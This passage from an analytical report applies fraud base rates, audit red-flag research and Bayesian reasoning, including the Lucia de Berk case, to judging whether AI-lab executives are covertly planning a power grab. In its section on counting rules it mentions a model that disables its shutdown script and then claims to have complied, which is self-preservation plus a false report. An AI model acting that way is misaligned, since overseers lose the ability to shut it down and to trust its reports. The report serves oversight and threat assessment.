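A lab's board that learns of sealed logs can usually follow up by asking for them, whereas polygraph screening has no comparable next step. The council noted that doctors can screen for fairly rare diseases with imperfect tests because they often have a better, more expensive test for the people who fail. It knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee.

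### How common corporate fraud is

The base rate is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and for lab leaders it also has the least evidence behind it. Executives at other companies are the obvious comparison, but official records include only the frauds that someone discovered.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the rest by dividing the rate of discovered fraud by the share of frauds that come to light. They estimated that share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent in late 2001, and about a fifth of large listed American companies were also its clients. These companies had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and investors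 were also searching the companies for similar fraud.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny of those clients exposed all their misconduct. If both assumptions are true, dividing the discovery rate at the other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light. For example, if investigators had found fraud at 3% of the Andersen group and 1% of the others, the share would be a third.

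A third is in fact what they found, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody later discovered. Dividing by a third gives roughly 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. (Securities fraud here means misleading investors about something important.)

The assumption about the scrutiny is probably false, but any frauds the new auditors missed would only push the true rate above 10%, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. The assumption about Andersen's clients matters more, because if they had been unusually dishonest, the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues tested this in several ways. Andersen's clients had looked no worse than other companies on eight measures before the collapse, and the gap in discoveries largely disappeared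 in 2004–2006, after the special attention had faded. This evidence is fairly convincing, though one of the two measures behind the one-third figure rests on only 21 cases.

The estimate also covers only large listed American companies between 1998 and 2005. The frauds are alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. The estimated rate depends heavily on what is counted. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large companies misreport their accounts in an average year, counting every misstatement more serious than a clerical error. They also cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs that suggests 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance.

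### Which comparison group fits lab leaders

For the mildest kind of wrongdoing at an AI lab, misleading a board or the public, 10% a year is a reasonable starting estimate. Lab executives are similar to executives of other large companies, and they have similar motives for wanting investors and directors to hear good news. The comparison is imperfect because a lab could hide a safety test without misstating its accounts, and few investors would sue over it.

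The engineer's conclusion changes greatly if she starts from 10%. If sealed logs are also ten times more likely when executives are misleading their board than when they are not, the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. (The ends of Dyck and colleagues' interval give 43% and 62%.) The same anomaly could therefore make ordinary misconduct about as likely as not while a covert power grab remained very improbable, so she would have good reason to tell a director that something may be wrong but very little reason to allege a coup.

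The 10% figure doesn't apply to power grabs. Executives commit securities fraud with ordinary tools and under common pressures, such as a bad quarter or a bonus that depends on the share price. A power grab would need much rarer ambitions and much stronger AI. There is also far less evidence about power grabs. Dyck and colleagues had data on thousands of companies and hundreds of discovered frauds, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and no established case of a power grab at any of them.

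The absence of known power grabs at AI labs is only weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose there have been 30 lab-years so far, an invented but plausible count. If power grabs happened in 9% of lab-years, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none. The clean record is therefore evidence against rates of 10% or more, but we can't use it to tell whether the rate is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. This reasoning also assumes that someone would have noticed any power grab. If two in three stayed hidden, as with corporate fraud, the record would be compatible with much higher rates.

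Spies inside security agencies are another comparison, since they too abuse a trusted position for a grave and secret purpose. The National Research Council mentions one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. It concluded that the rate of major security threats in such agencies is almost certainly far below 1%, and thought the rate for the gravest threats would be low even if the true number were ten times the number reported in the press. But that rate is per employee, while the example's is per company per year, and an FBI agent can't rewrite the bureau's access rules. The two comparison groups differ too widely for either to establish the rate for lab leaders. The example's 1 in 500 falls between their rates but isn't derived from either.

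### The objection that the base rate is invented

A sceptic could say that this makes the exercise worthless. If the 1 in 500 is invented, then so is the 2%, and presenting it as the result of a calculation makes a guess look more reliable than it is. Zlotnick reports similar complaints from intelligence analysts, who pointed out that they would never agree on exact numbers and found it unnatural to express their beliefs in numbers.

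Zlotnick gives the usual reply, that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much but can't see where. He writes that there is "no escaping some starting estimate". The engineer who concludes from the sealed logs alone that her bosses are probably plotting has made one too. A likelihood ratio of 10 takes her past 50% only if she started above 1 in 11, so she must have assumed that such plots are about as common as corporate fraud. She might well drop the conclusion if someone pointed out that assumption.

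A better reply is to try a range of base rates and see whether the conclusion holds. The council did this with its polygraph figures, reasoning that people never know the true base rate in screening but can usually put rough bounds on it. The table shows the same check for the sealed logs.

| Assumed base rate, per lab-year | Probability of a plan after the anomaly | Innocent years per guilty year, among years with the anomaly | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
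|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 5 | 49 |
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 50 | 499 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 500 | 4,999 |

Across the whole table, one anomaly of this strength leaves a covert plan unlikely. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to defend a base rate well above 1 in 50, and the evidence for one is thin. But a board might reasonably respond differently to a 17% probability than to a 0.2% one. The calculation can't determine the right response, partly because the decision to act also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

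The objection is stronger when applied to the future. The past rate of power grabs comes from years when AI was weaker, and it could rise as the systems improve if Forethought is right about opportunists. Zlotnick warned that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time because governments change their minds. A clean audit of executives would lose value in the same way.

Although a lab can't measure its base rate, it can measure how often the anomaly occurs in innocent years, and that number has a large effect on the probability of a plot. Even if every plot involved sealed logs, instead of 60% of them, the probability in the main example would rise only from 2% to about 3%. But if innocent restrictions led to sealed logs in 0.6% of years instead of 6%, the likelihood ratio would be 100 and the probability about 17%. One company has too few years of records to establish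 a rate that low, so several labs would have to pool theirs.

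## What audit research found about red flags

The engineer's calculation used two figures that nobody has for AI labs: how often sealed logs appear when executives are doing something wrong, and how often they appear when nothing is wrong. Auditors have tried for decades to get similar figures for company fraud. Even with better material, including accounts in a standard format and hundreds of known frauds, their results are mixed. Some red flags do separate dishonest companies from honest ones, but in some experiments auditors with a list of flags assessed a real fraud less accurately than auditors without one.

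### Why auditors keep lists, and what the standards require

Large audit firms were circulating lists of red flags by the 1970s. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags to Assess the Risk of Management Fraud* mentions one from Touche Ross in 1974 and another from Coopers and Lybrand in 1977. Most auditors encounter very few major frauds in a career, and these lists let them learn from other people's cases. American standard-setters later wrote red flags into their rules. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99 Red Flags*, counts 25 in one standard and 42 in its successor.

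Auditors of companies listed in the United States now follow PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates them. It groups its examples of red flags under three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs, known as the *fraud triangle*:

- **Pressure:** someone has a reason to commit fraud, such as a bonus that depends on the share price.
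- **Opportunity:** circumstances allow it, for instance because nobody checks the finance chief's entries.
- **Rationalisation:** the person can justify it to himself, perhaps as a temporary misstatement that next quarter's sales will put right.

People usually trace the fraud triangle to the sociologist Donald Cressey, who interviewed imprisoned embezzlers in the mid-20th century. It easily fits the five executives in the engineer's company, since a rival is about to release a stronger model (pressure), they control who reads the logs (opportunity), and they think the board would only panic (rationalisation). It would fit five honest executives in much the same way, because they also have rivals and control the logs.

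For an AI lab, the most useful part of the standard concerns *management override*. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors and theft, such as a second signature on large payments. Controls work fairly well against junior staff, but senior managers can tell people to ignore them or can change the records directly. American auditors must therefore treat override as a fraud risk at every company, however honest the managers seem, and must take three steps to address it.

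Auditors test journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, and look especially for warning signs such as entries by people who don't normally make them, entries at the end of the period with little explanation, and round numbers. They compare last year's accounting estimates with what happened, to see whether management tends to err in a direction that suits it. For any large, unusual transaction, they find out its business purpose, read the documents and check that the right people approved it.

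International rules also treat override as a risk at every company. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) revised its fraud standard, ISA 240, in July 2025. According to IAASB (2025), the revision clarifies responsibilities, introduces a "fraud lens" for assessing risks, and makes auditors' reports more open. IAASB's fact sheet says the revised standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether it helps.

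Auditors aren't supposed to treat a red flag as proof. The PCAOB gives innocent explanations for several of its examples: a missing contract may have been misfiled, and an employee who alleges fraud may be mistaken. If auditors find evidence of fraud by senior management, they should report it directly to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

### Which flags separate fraud from honest business

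A list compiled from past frauds will describe past frauds well. The harder test is whether its items are less common at honest companies.

Albrecht and Romney designed the list of red flags in *Auditing Implications Derived from a Review of Cases and Articles Relating to Fraud* as an early warning system, and kept flags that they could tie to at least one past fraud. That criterion excludes few flags, since almost any feature of business has accompanied some fraud. In a follow-up, *Red-Flagging Management Fraud* (1986), they asked audit partners about 87 flags. Only about a third came out as significant predictors, and those tended to concern managers' personal characteristics rather than the company's circumstances. Moyes describes this result as what the partners perceived, so it is weaker evidence than a count of flags in company records would be, although people often cite it as a test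 of which flags separate fraudulent from honest companies.

For *Auditors' Experience with Material Irregularities*, Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham (1989) surveyed audit partners at the firm now called KPMG about frauds they had encountered. The researchers sorted the warning signs into three groups that closely match the fraud triangle: conditions that allow fraud, motives for it, and attitudes that excuse it. At least one sign from each group was present in 86% of the management frauds.

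This supports the idea that fraud needs all three, but an auditor who finds all three still can't tell from it how worried to be. Suppose 60% of honest companies would also show at least one sign from each group. The figure is invented, but believable given how broad the groups are. The likelihood ratio would then be 86 ÷ 60, or about 1.4, which is hardly worth acting on. Finding no signs from one group would be somewhat more informative. That would happen at 14% of fraudulent companies and 40% of honest ones, which would cut the odds of fraud to about a third, so the triangle may be more useful for reassuring auditors than for raising suspicion.

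Research on red flags is more useful when it includes a comparison group. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2000) points out that a well-known earlier study of frauds, sponsored by a group of American accounting bodies called COSO, did not compare fraud companies with companies without fraud. The 2000 paper makes that comparison in technology, health care and financial services. The fraud companies had weaker oversight than others in their industries, with less independent boards and audit committees. Directors can check for these weaknesses without judging anyone's character.

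Auditors themselves, however, tend to trust flags about attitude and rationalisation. External and internal auditors both rated these the most effective of the 42 flags in Moyes's survey. In an earlier survey he describes, client dishonesty ranked highest among the attitude flags. Yet the PCAOB warns that auditors may be unable to observe attitudes at all. The signs auditors trust most are therefore among the hardest to see before a fraud comes out, and dishonesty is close to what they are trying to detect. Moyes's ratings also measure opinions that auditors have had few chances to check. Loebbecke and colleagues drew the same conclusion from how seldom the audit partners in their study had encountered fraud.

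### What happens when auditors use the lists

Pincus (1989) ran the best-known experiment on red flags, *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*. She asked practising auditors to assess the risk of fraud from audit material, some with a red-flag questionnaire and others without one. The auditors with the questionnaire gathered information more completely and consistently, an advantage Hayes (2006) notes in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision to Use a Decision Aid*. But the questionnaire did not improve their judgments, and the auditors without it did better on the case that was actually a fraud.

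In 2004, Asare and Wright also used material from a real fraud and similarly found that auditors who used a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those who had none.

One plausible reason is that a long list produces many reassuring answers. An auditor who ticks "no" thirty times and "yes" four times may feel that the company has passed, even though the four could matter more than the thirty. Professional guidance at the time gave auditors no method for measuring or combining flags. A board using the ten-row table from earlier in this report could make the same mistake. If executives had exempted themselves from monitoring but the other nine rows were clean, a summary of "nine out of ten satisfactory" would hide the one serious finding.

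Telling auditors to take fraud more seriously can make them more careful without making them better at telling honest companies from fraudulent ones. Hayes describes a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman, when a new standard was about to require auditors to assess the risk of fraud separately from other risks. Auditors who worked under the new requirement spent longer reading the red flags and planned more hours of work, but they planned more hours for the honest company as well as for the fraudulent one.

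Aids that do some of the weighing of evidence seem to work better than checklists. In 1997 Eining and colleagues compared auditors who had no aid, a checklist, a statistical model, or an expert system, meaning software that takes the user through the evidence in a structured dialogue. Hayes reports that auditors with the expert system assessed the likelihood of fraud best, followed by those with the statistical model. Those with a checklist or no aid did worse. The researchers thought the dialogue helped by making auditors more willing to rely on the system.

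Bell and Carcello (2000) tested a statistical model directly against auditors' own judgment in *A Decision Aid for Assessing the Likelihood of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*. They had 77 audits with fraud and 305 without. Their model was a logistic regression, which gives each risk factor a weight, adds the weights of the factors present, and converts the total into a probability. Most of the factors on the usual lists dropped out. Those that remained were:

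- a weak control environment
- rapid growth
- poor or inconsistent profits compared with the industry
- undue emphasis on meeting earnings forecasts
- managers who had lied to the auditors or been evasive
- whether the company was publicly or privately owned
- a weak control environment *together with* an aggressive attitude to financial reporting

The model was significantly more accurate than practising auditors on the fraud cases, and there was no significant difference on the honest ones, so it caught more fraud without obviously raising more false alarms. This is good evidence that a short, weighted list of red flags can detect fraud better than experienced auditors using a long, unweighted list.

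The probabilities still need two adjustments before anyone relies on them. A fifth of the audits in the sample involved fraud, far more than an auditor would meet in ordinary work, so the probabilities would be much too high without a correction for the base rate. Hindsight probably also influenced some of the answers, because it is easier to record that managers were evasive once everyone knows what they were hiding.

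A more recent experiment on auditors' fraud work, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, suggests another way to improve on a checklist. The researcher prompted some auditors to link the red flags explicitly to what the client's managers were trying to achieve, and those auditors identified more of the relevant risks than auditors without the prompt. This is close to Grabo's advice to start from the suspected plan, and it takes almost no effort to try.

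### Scores calculated from the accounts

Other researchers have looked for signs of manipulation in published accounts without using auditors' judgment. The most widely used result is Messod Beneish's M-score, from *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). Most of the M-score's eight inputs compare this year's figures with last year's.

| Input | How to calculate it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
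| Receivables | Unpaid customer bills as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 |
| Gross margin | Last year's margin ÷ this year's | 0.528 |
| Asset quality | Share of assets that are neither current assets nor property and equipment, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 |
| Sales growth | This year's sales ÷ last year's | 0.892 |
| Depreciation | Last year's rate of depreciation ÷ this year's | 0.115 |
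| Overheads | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 |
| Debt | Debt as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 |
| Accruals | Profit that has not arrived as cash, as a share of total assets | 4.679 |

The M-score is −4.84 plus the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. A company where nothing changed from last year, and whose profits all arrived as cash, scores −2.48. If the company invents customers who never pay, its unpaid bills might rise from 10% of sales to 15%. That would raise the receivables input from 1 to 1.5 and add 0.46 to the score. If the uncollected profit also equaled 10% of total assets, the accruals input would add another 0.47. The total would then be about −1.55, above −1.78, a common cutoff for suspecting manipulation.

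Beneish fitted the model to companies that had manipulated their earnings and a much larger group not known to have done so. At one cutoff, it flagged 76% of the manipulators and 17.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Among companies he had left out of the fitting, it flagged about half of the manipulators, which is a fairer guide to its performance in practice. Even with a likelihood ratio of 4.3, if 1 company in 100 is manipulating its earnings, only about 4% of the companies the model flags will be manipulators.

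Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) built the F-score in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, using 676 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, had accused of misstating their accounts. The simplest version uses seven facts:

- accruals
- the change in unpaid customer bills
- the change in inventory
- the share of assets that are neither cash nor property and equipment
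- the change in cash sales
- the change in return on assets
- whether the company has issued shares or debt

The model turns these into a probability of misstatement and divides it by the average probability for all companies, about 0.37% in a given year. A score of 1 means average risk, and a score of 2 means twice the average. This makes it harder to mistake a high score for a high probability. A company with an F-score of 3 still has only about a 1% chance of being one the regulator would accuse.

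With the cutoff at 1, the F-score caught a little over two-thirds of the misstatements, but it also flagged more than a third of the other company-years. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged company-years contained a known misstatement. A regulator with thousands of companies to choose from could still use the score to decide where to look first, but a flag would be a poor reason to accuse a particular finance chief.

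Financial figures do not naturally reveal fraud. *Can financial ratios detect fraudulent financial reporting?* compared 79 fraudulent companies with honest ones of similar size, in the same industry and period. Models that used ordinary financial ratios misclassified between 58% and 98% of the fraudulent companies. The M-score and F-score do better partly because their designers chose inputs that would show signs of particular kinds of cheating, such as sales that never turn into cash.

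All of these studies also count a company as fraudulent only if somebody caught it. If Dyck and colleagues are right that about two in three frauds stay hidden, some of the companies labeled honest had committed fraud, and the models may have learned to recognize only the kinds of fraud that get caught.

### How caught fraudsters behave

Executives leave traces outside the accounts too. The largest collection of such evidence comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators each described the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025, and 2,402 of the responses were usable. The survey asked whether the culprit had shown any of 20 behavioural red flags. In 84% of cases the culprit had shown at least one. The most common were:

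- living beyond one's means (39%)
- financial difficulties (29%)
- an unusually close association with a supplier or customer (17%)
- unwillingness to share duties (12%)

The survey can't show how strongly living beyond one's means indicates fraud, because it covers only people whom investigators had identified as fraudsters. The likelihood ratio also depends on the share of honest employees who appear to live beyond their means, which the survey didn't measure. If that share is 10%, the ratio is 3.9. If it is 39%, the same as among the fraudsters, the flag is not evidence either way. If it is 50%, an employee who appears to live beyond their means is slightly less likely than average to be a fraudster.

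The 84% is even less informative, for the same reason that a board learns little from hearing only that one of its 20 indicators has gone off. If each behaviour independently fitted just 5% of honest employees, the ratio would be about 1.3. Investigators also answered after they knew who was guilty, which makes behaviour such as driving an expensive car look more significant than it did at the time.

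The survey does support comparisons between kinds of fraud. Excessive pressure from inside the organisation was present in 16% of financial statement frauds but only 5% of all cases. Once an investigator knows there is a fraud, she could use this difference to guess which kind it is, but it doesn't help her decide whether there is one.

In *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) compared chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with and without known fraud. They searched public records for legal infractions, including traffic offences and more serious ones, and for ownership of luxury goods such as expensive cars, boats and houses.

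Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud, but executives with luxury goods were not. The red flag that fraud examiners report most often is living beyond one's means. This doesn't contradict the result for luxury goods, because a chief executive can often afford a boat, whereas a bookkeeper who buys one may be living beyond her means. But it does mean that a flag can be common among fraudsters and still be of little use for identifying fraud by executives.

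Companies run by chief executives with expensive tastes had a higher risk of fraud by *other* insiders and of unintentional accounting errors. Boards also tended to monitor less closely during those executives' tenure. Davidson and colleagues interpret this pattern as a looser culture of control, but it is a correlation, and companies with loose controls may choose such executives.

The finding about weaker monitoring is more useful to a lab's board than the one about legal records, because a board can check how closely it monitors executives and improve its monitoring if needed. It should probably not look up executives' speeding tickets. The finding about legal records concerns accounting fraud, and many honest people have a record of some kind, so using it as a flag would cast unfair suspicion on many of them.

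In the examiners' survey, 43% of the frauds were detected through tips, nearly three times as many as through the next most common source, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Owners and executives committed only about a sixth of the frauds, but they caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. They were also more likely to escape internal punishment (12% compared with 2%).

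### What carries over to an AI lab

Accounting fraud scores such as the M-score do not transfer to AI labs. Anyone can calculate an M-score for thousands of companies because accounting rules define receivables and depreciation in much the same way for all of them, but no such rules exist for model access or computing power. One lab may log every request to an internal model under a person's name, while another logs only the team, and the two may disagree about when a restricted test becomes internal use.

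The larger problem is the lack of cases to learn from, which even perfect records would not solve. Dechow and colleagues studied 676 accused companies. Tseng and Chang, in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, built a model like Bell and Carcello's from a much smaller sample, which still included 45 frauds. Without cases, nobody could calculate weights for the ten indicators in the earlier table, even if several labs pooled their logs to establish baselines.

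Many of the auditors' flags would also be useless for telling one lab from another. The PCAOB lists strong competition, rapid growth, the need to raise money, and pay that depends heavily on shares. These describe most frontier AI companies most of the time, so they are a good reason to check all the labs rather than to suspect any one of them.

Flags about oversight should transfer better because they don't depend on what the company makes. The same standard lists domination of management by a small group without compensating controls, and restrictions on auditors' access to people or information. Its list of conditions that make theft easier includes inadequate control over access to computer records and inadequate review of system logs. This is nearly the engineer's situation, but sealed logs may not have the same likelihood ratio in a lab as in a company whose warehouse staff steal laptops.

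The rule about management override is probably the most useful, because it works without likelihood ratios. A lab's auditor could assume that executives can bypass the controls and test every quarter for signs that they have, whether or not anyone suspects them. She would sample monitoring exemptions, special grants of access and large computing jobs, and look first at those that resemble suspicious journal entries. One of the first she checked would be an exemption entered without a reason at 11 p.m. on the day before an outside evaluation, by an administrator who doesn't normally handle exemptions. She would also ask the purpose of the five executives' restriction, read the decision and check who approved it.

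She could also review executives' past claims, as the auditors review past estimates. If executives announced eight "temporary" restrictions last year and six are still in force, she has more reason to doubt that the next one will be temporary. A routine check isn't an accusation, so executives would find it harder to take offence or refuse.

A lab could get some evidence about hits by staging drills. With the board's approval, a trusted employee would request a logging exemption on a thin pretext, and the board would see whether anyone questioned it. If nobody did in five of six attempts, the control would clearly be weak. But the drills would probably make the lab look better at catching its leaders than it is, because the employee would be acting, like the volunteers who committed mock crimes in the polygraph studies, and a real executive would have more authority and a better cover story.

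## Combining several indicators

The sealed logs left the engineer's suspicion of a covert plan at about 2%. Suppose that two more signs now turn up. The finance team finds a large computing job that has run for three weeks with no project name or owner, and an outside evaluator mentions that her group has been testing an older version of the model than the one the executives use. Like the sealed logs, each of these appears in 60% of years with a plan and 6% of innocent years, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. (These figures are invented, as before.)

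If the three signs are independent, she can multiply their ratios to get 1,000. This turns odds of 1 to 499 into 1,000 to 499, a probability of about 67%. Of 50,000 lab-years, 100 would contain a plan. All three signs would appear in about 22 of those years and in about 11 of the 49,900 innocent ones.

But suppose honest companies usually seal their logs because someone has broken into their systems. After a break-in, lawyers close the logs, a forensic team re-runs the model in an unnamed job to avoid alerting a suspected insider, and the company stops sending new versions to outsiders. Among honest companies with sealed logs, perhaps 40% would then also have an unnamed computing job, and 40% of those would also be giving evaluators an older version. Each of the two new signs now has a likelihood ratio of only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The combined ratio is 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5, and the probability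 of a plan is about 4%. All three signs still appear in 22 guilty years, but they now also appear in about 480 innocent ones.

The engineer has seen exactly the same things in both versions, which differ in what statisticians call conditional independence. Two signs are conditionally independent if, once you know whether the executives are guilty or innocent, seeing one doesn't change how likely you are to see the other. Here that depends on whether something innocent, such as a break-in, tends to produce both signs, not on whether a covert plan does.

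Strictly, an investigator should ask how much more likely each new sign is if there is a plan than if there isn't, *given the signs she already has*. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) set out this version of Bayes' rule in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*. They think this ratio is particularly hard to estimate because it is difficult to see how pieces of evidence are related. A lab has no figures for it either, but an investigator can ask what ordinary event would produce both signs and then check whether it took place.

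Dependence between indicators can also make a combination stronger evidence. A company that restricts a model for security reasons would normally watch the remaining users more closely, so an honest restriction makes a monitoring exemption less likely. If exemptions appear in 6% of innocent years overall but only 2% of those with a security restriction, an exemption alongside a restriction has a likelihood ratio of 30 instead of 10.

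### Counting rules

A board that finds all this too complicated might prefer to investigate whenever three or more indicators appear. Each indicator has a likelihood ratio of 10, but this rule's ratio is lower than 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, because the board would accept *any* three.

With 20 independent indicators, there are 1,140 sets of three. If each indicator appears in 6% of innocent years, about 11.5% of innocent years will have three or more. Nearly every guilty year will too, so the ratio is 100 ÷ 11.5, or a little under 9. Meeting the three-sign rule is therefore slightly weaker evidence than the sealed logs alone, and a director who hears only that the lab has met it should put the probability of a plan at just under 2%.

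Requiring more signs helps much less if they tend to appear together. If the 20 indicators are independent, fewer than 1 innocent year in 1,000 would show six or more, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1,150. But suppose that in one innocent year out of 20 the company has a crisis, such as a break-in or a chaotic reorganisation, in which each indicator has a 40% chance of appearing. Suppose also that the indicators are rarer in other innocent years, so that each still appears in 6% of innocent years overall. About 4.4% of innocent years would then show six or more signs, and the ratio would fall to about 23. A board that assumed independence would put the probability of wrongdoing at 70% when it was really 4%. Its records for each separate indicator would look the same either way, so it would also need to record which signs appeared together.

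The Institute for Security and Technology uses a rule of this kind in its warning levels for AI systems, where three converging indicators are enough for level 4 and two for level 3. Its list has only seven indicators, so far fewer innocent cases would reach three than with a longer list. At the same invented rates, and if the indicators were independent, 0.6% of innocent cases would show three or more, and the ratio would be about 140.

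They are unlikely to be independent, however, because their definitions overlap. Scheming is hard to do without deception, and the institute counts concealing errors as self-preserving behaviour. A model that disabled its shutdown script and then claimed to have complied could count under all three headings from one episode. This may not matter much for the institute's purpose, which is to grade how serious a situation is, but it would matter a great deal if a lab's board used the same rule to decide whether its executives were guilty of wrongdoing. The board could count a single undocumented decision three times, as concealment, evasion of oversight and unauthorised use of resources.

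### Signs that are absent

The three-sign rule also leaves out the signs that are absent. Suppose the lab's auditors check all 20 indicators, find exactly three and confirm that the other 17 have not occurred. A plan that produces each sign 60% of the time would be expected to produce about twelve. Each absence has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 94, or about 0.43, because a sign is missing in 40% of guilty years and 94% of innocent ones. Seventeen absences reduce the original ratio of 1,000 to about 0.0005, so the full result is about 2,000 times more likely if the executives are innocent.

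With these figures, the auditors would need to find six signs before the whole list raised the probability of guilt, and eight before it made guilt more likely than not, given a base rate of 1 in 500.

This works only for signs that somebody has looked for. If the auditors found three signs and had properly checked for only five of the others, the combined ratio would be about 14, which is still evidence of a plan. About eight clean checks would cancel the three findings. The answer therefore depends heavily on Grabo's distinction between a true negative and a lack of information. The calculation also assumes that guilty executives hide nothing. This assumption favors them, and a later section discusses it.

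Green and colleagues apply similar reasoning to suspected medical murders. If investigators follow up a cluster of deaths in a neutral way and find nothing else, that may strongly indicate that the cluster was a coincidence or had a cause other than murder. An investigator should probably write down what she expects to find before she starts, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a clever culprit would have left no trace. According to Gill and colleagues, the Dutch judges in the Lucia de Berk case took the lack of evidence about how she had killed many of her supposed victims as a sign of her cunning.

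### The nurse and the 1 in 342 million

De Berk was a paediatric nurse in The Hague. Her colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality. Then, in 2001, a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials searched their records and identified other deaths and resuscitations on her shifts that they now considered suspicious. Investigators then looked for more such incidents at another hospital where she had worked.

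Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, calculated for the court how likely an innocent nurse was to have been present at so many incidents. He assumed that incidents fell at random across all the shifts on a ward. The last column of the table uses his method.

| Ward | Shifts | Her shifts | Incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
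| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers saw that it was unfair to single out de Berk on the children's ward, since the cluster there was the reason for suspecting her. He therefore multiplied that ward's probability by 27, the number of nurses who worked there, to get about 1 in 335,000. Then he multiplied the three wards' results together and got 1 in 342 million.

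Elffers multiplied p-values, whereas the engineer multiplied the likelihood ratios of her three signs. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. It is almost always below 1, so adding a ward almost always makes the product smaller, even if nothing unusual happened there. An uninformative sign has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the product unchanged. Meester and colleagues imagine a nurse with an ordinary record on each of 100 wards. Her p-value would be about a half on each, and multiplying them would give about 1 in 10^30. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) point out in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* that this method makes a nurse more likely to come under suspicion simply because she has worked in several hospitals.

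Ronald Fisher's textbook method for combining p-values gives about 1 in 1.6 million when applied to Elffers's three figures. (Gill's later paper on nurse cases gives 1 in 1,000, but that doesn't follow from the probabilities above.) Pooling the three wards into a single test gives a similar result, 1 in 3.8 million. The faulty multiplication therefore exaggerated the coincidence by a factor of about 100 or 200, but even the corrected figure could have alarmed a court.

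Assuming that every nurse faces the same risk of an incident on every shift was a more serious error. Nurses work different shifts with different patients, and a nurse usually decides whether to call the doctor, which is what makes an event an "incident". Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the incident rate vary between nurses. At the average rate, de Berk would have had about three incidents in her 201 shifts, but she had 14. In their model, an innocent nurse has a 1 in 49 chance of having 14 or more.

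That figure is also uncertain. They had no data on how much nurses differ, and their model assumes a lot of variation, with one nurse having at least twice the other's rate in two-thirds of random pairs. But it shows that most of the astonishing number came from an assumption nobody in court had tested.

The counts were also unreliable, because they depended on the suspicion they were supposed to test. Several medical experts classed incidents as inexplicable *because* de Berk had been there. Staff compiled the data partly from memory, knowing whom the police suspected. Gill and colleagues report that when one incident was found to have happened during her holiday, it was no longer counted as an incident. Elffers had also assumed that the children's ward had seen unusually many incidents. The ward had none the year before, but it had even more the year before that, when it had a different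 name. The hospital's director had not told the investigators this.

Meester and colleagues tried leaving out the children's ward, since its data had prompted the suspicion, and corrected an error in the number of shifts de Berk had worked on ward 41. The two Red Cross wards alone gave a probability of about 1 in 45. This is weak evidence that she had more incidents than her colleagues, and it doesn't explain why she might have.

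The court convicted her in 2003. The appeal judges, who convicted her again in 2004, wrote that statistical calculation had played no part in their verdict and that they relied on medical evidence. But they used toxicological findings about one death to help classify the other deaths as murders, and many of the medical opinions about those deaths already depended on the duty roster, so the medical and statistical evidence were largely the same evidence. The case collapsed when the toxicological argument failed, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

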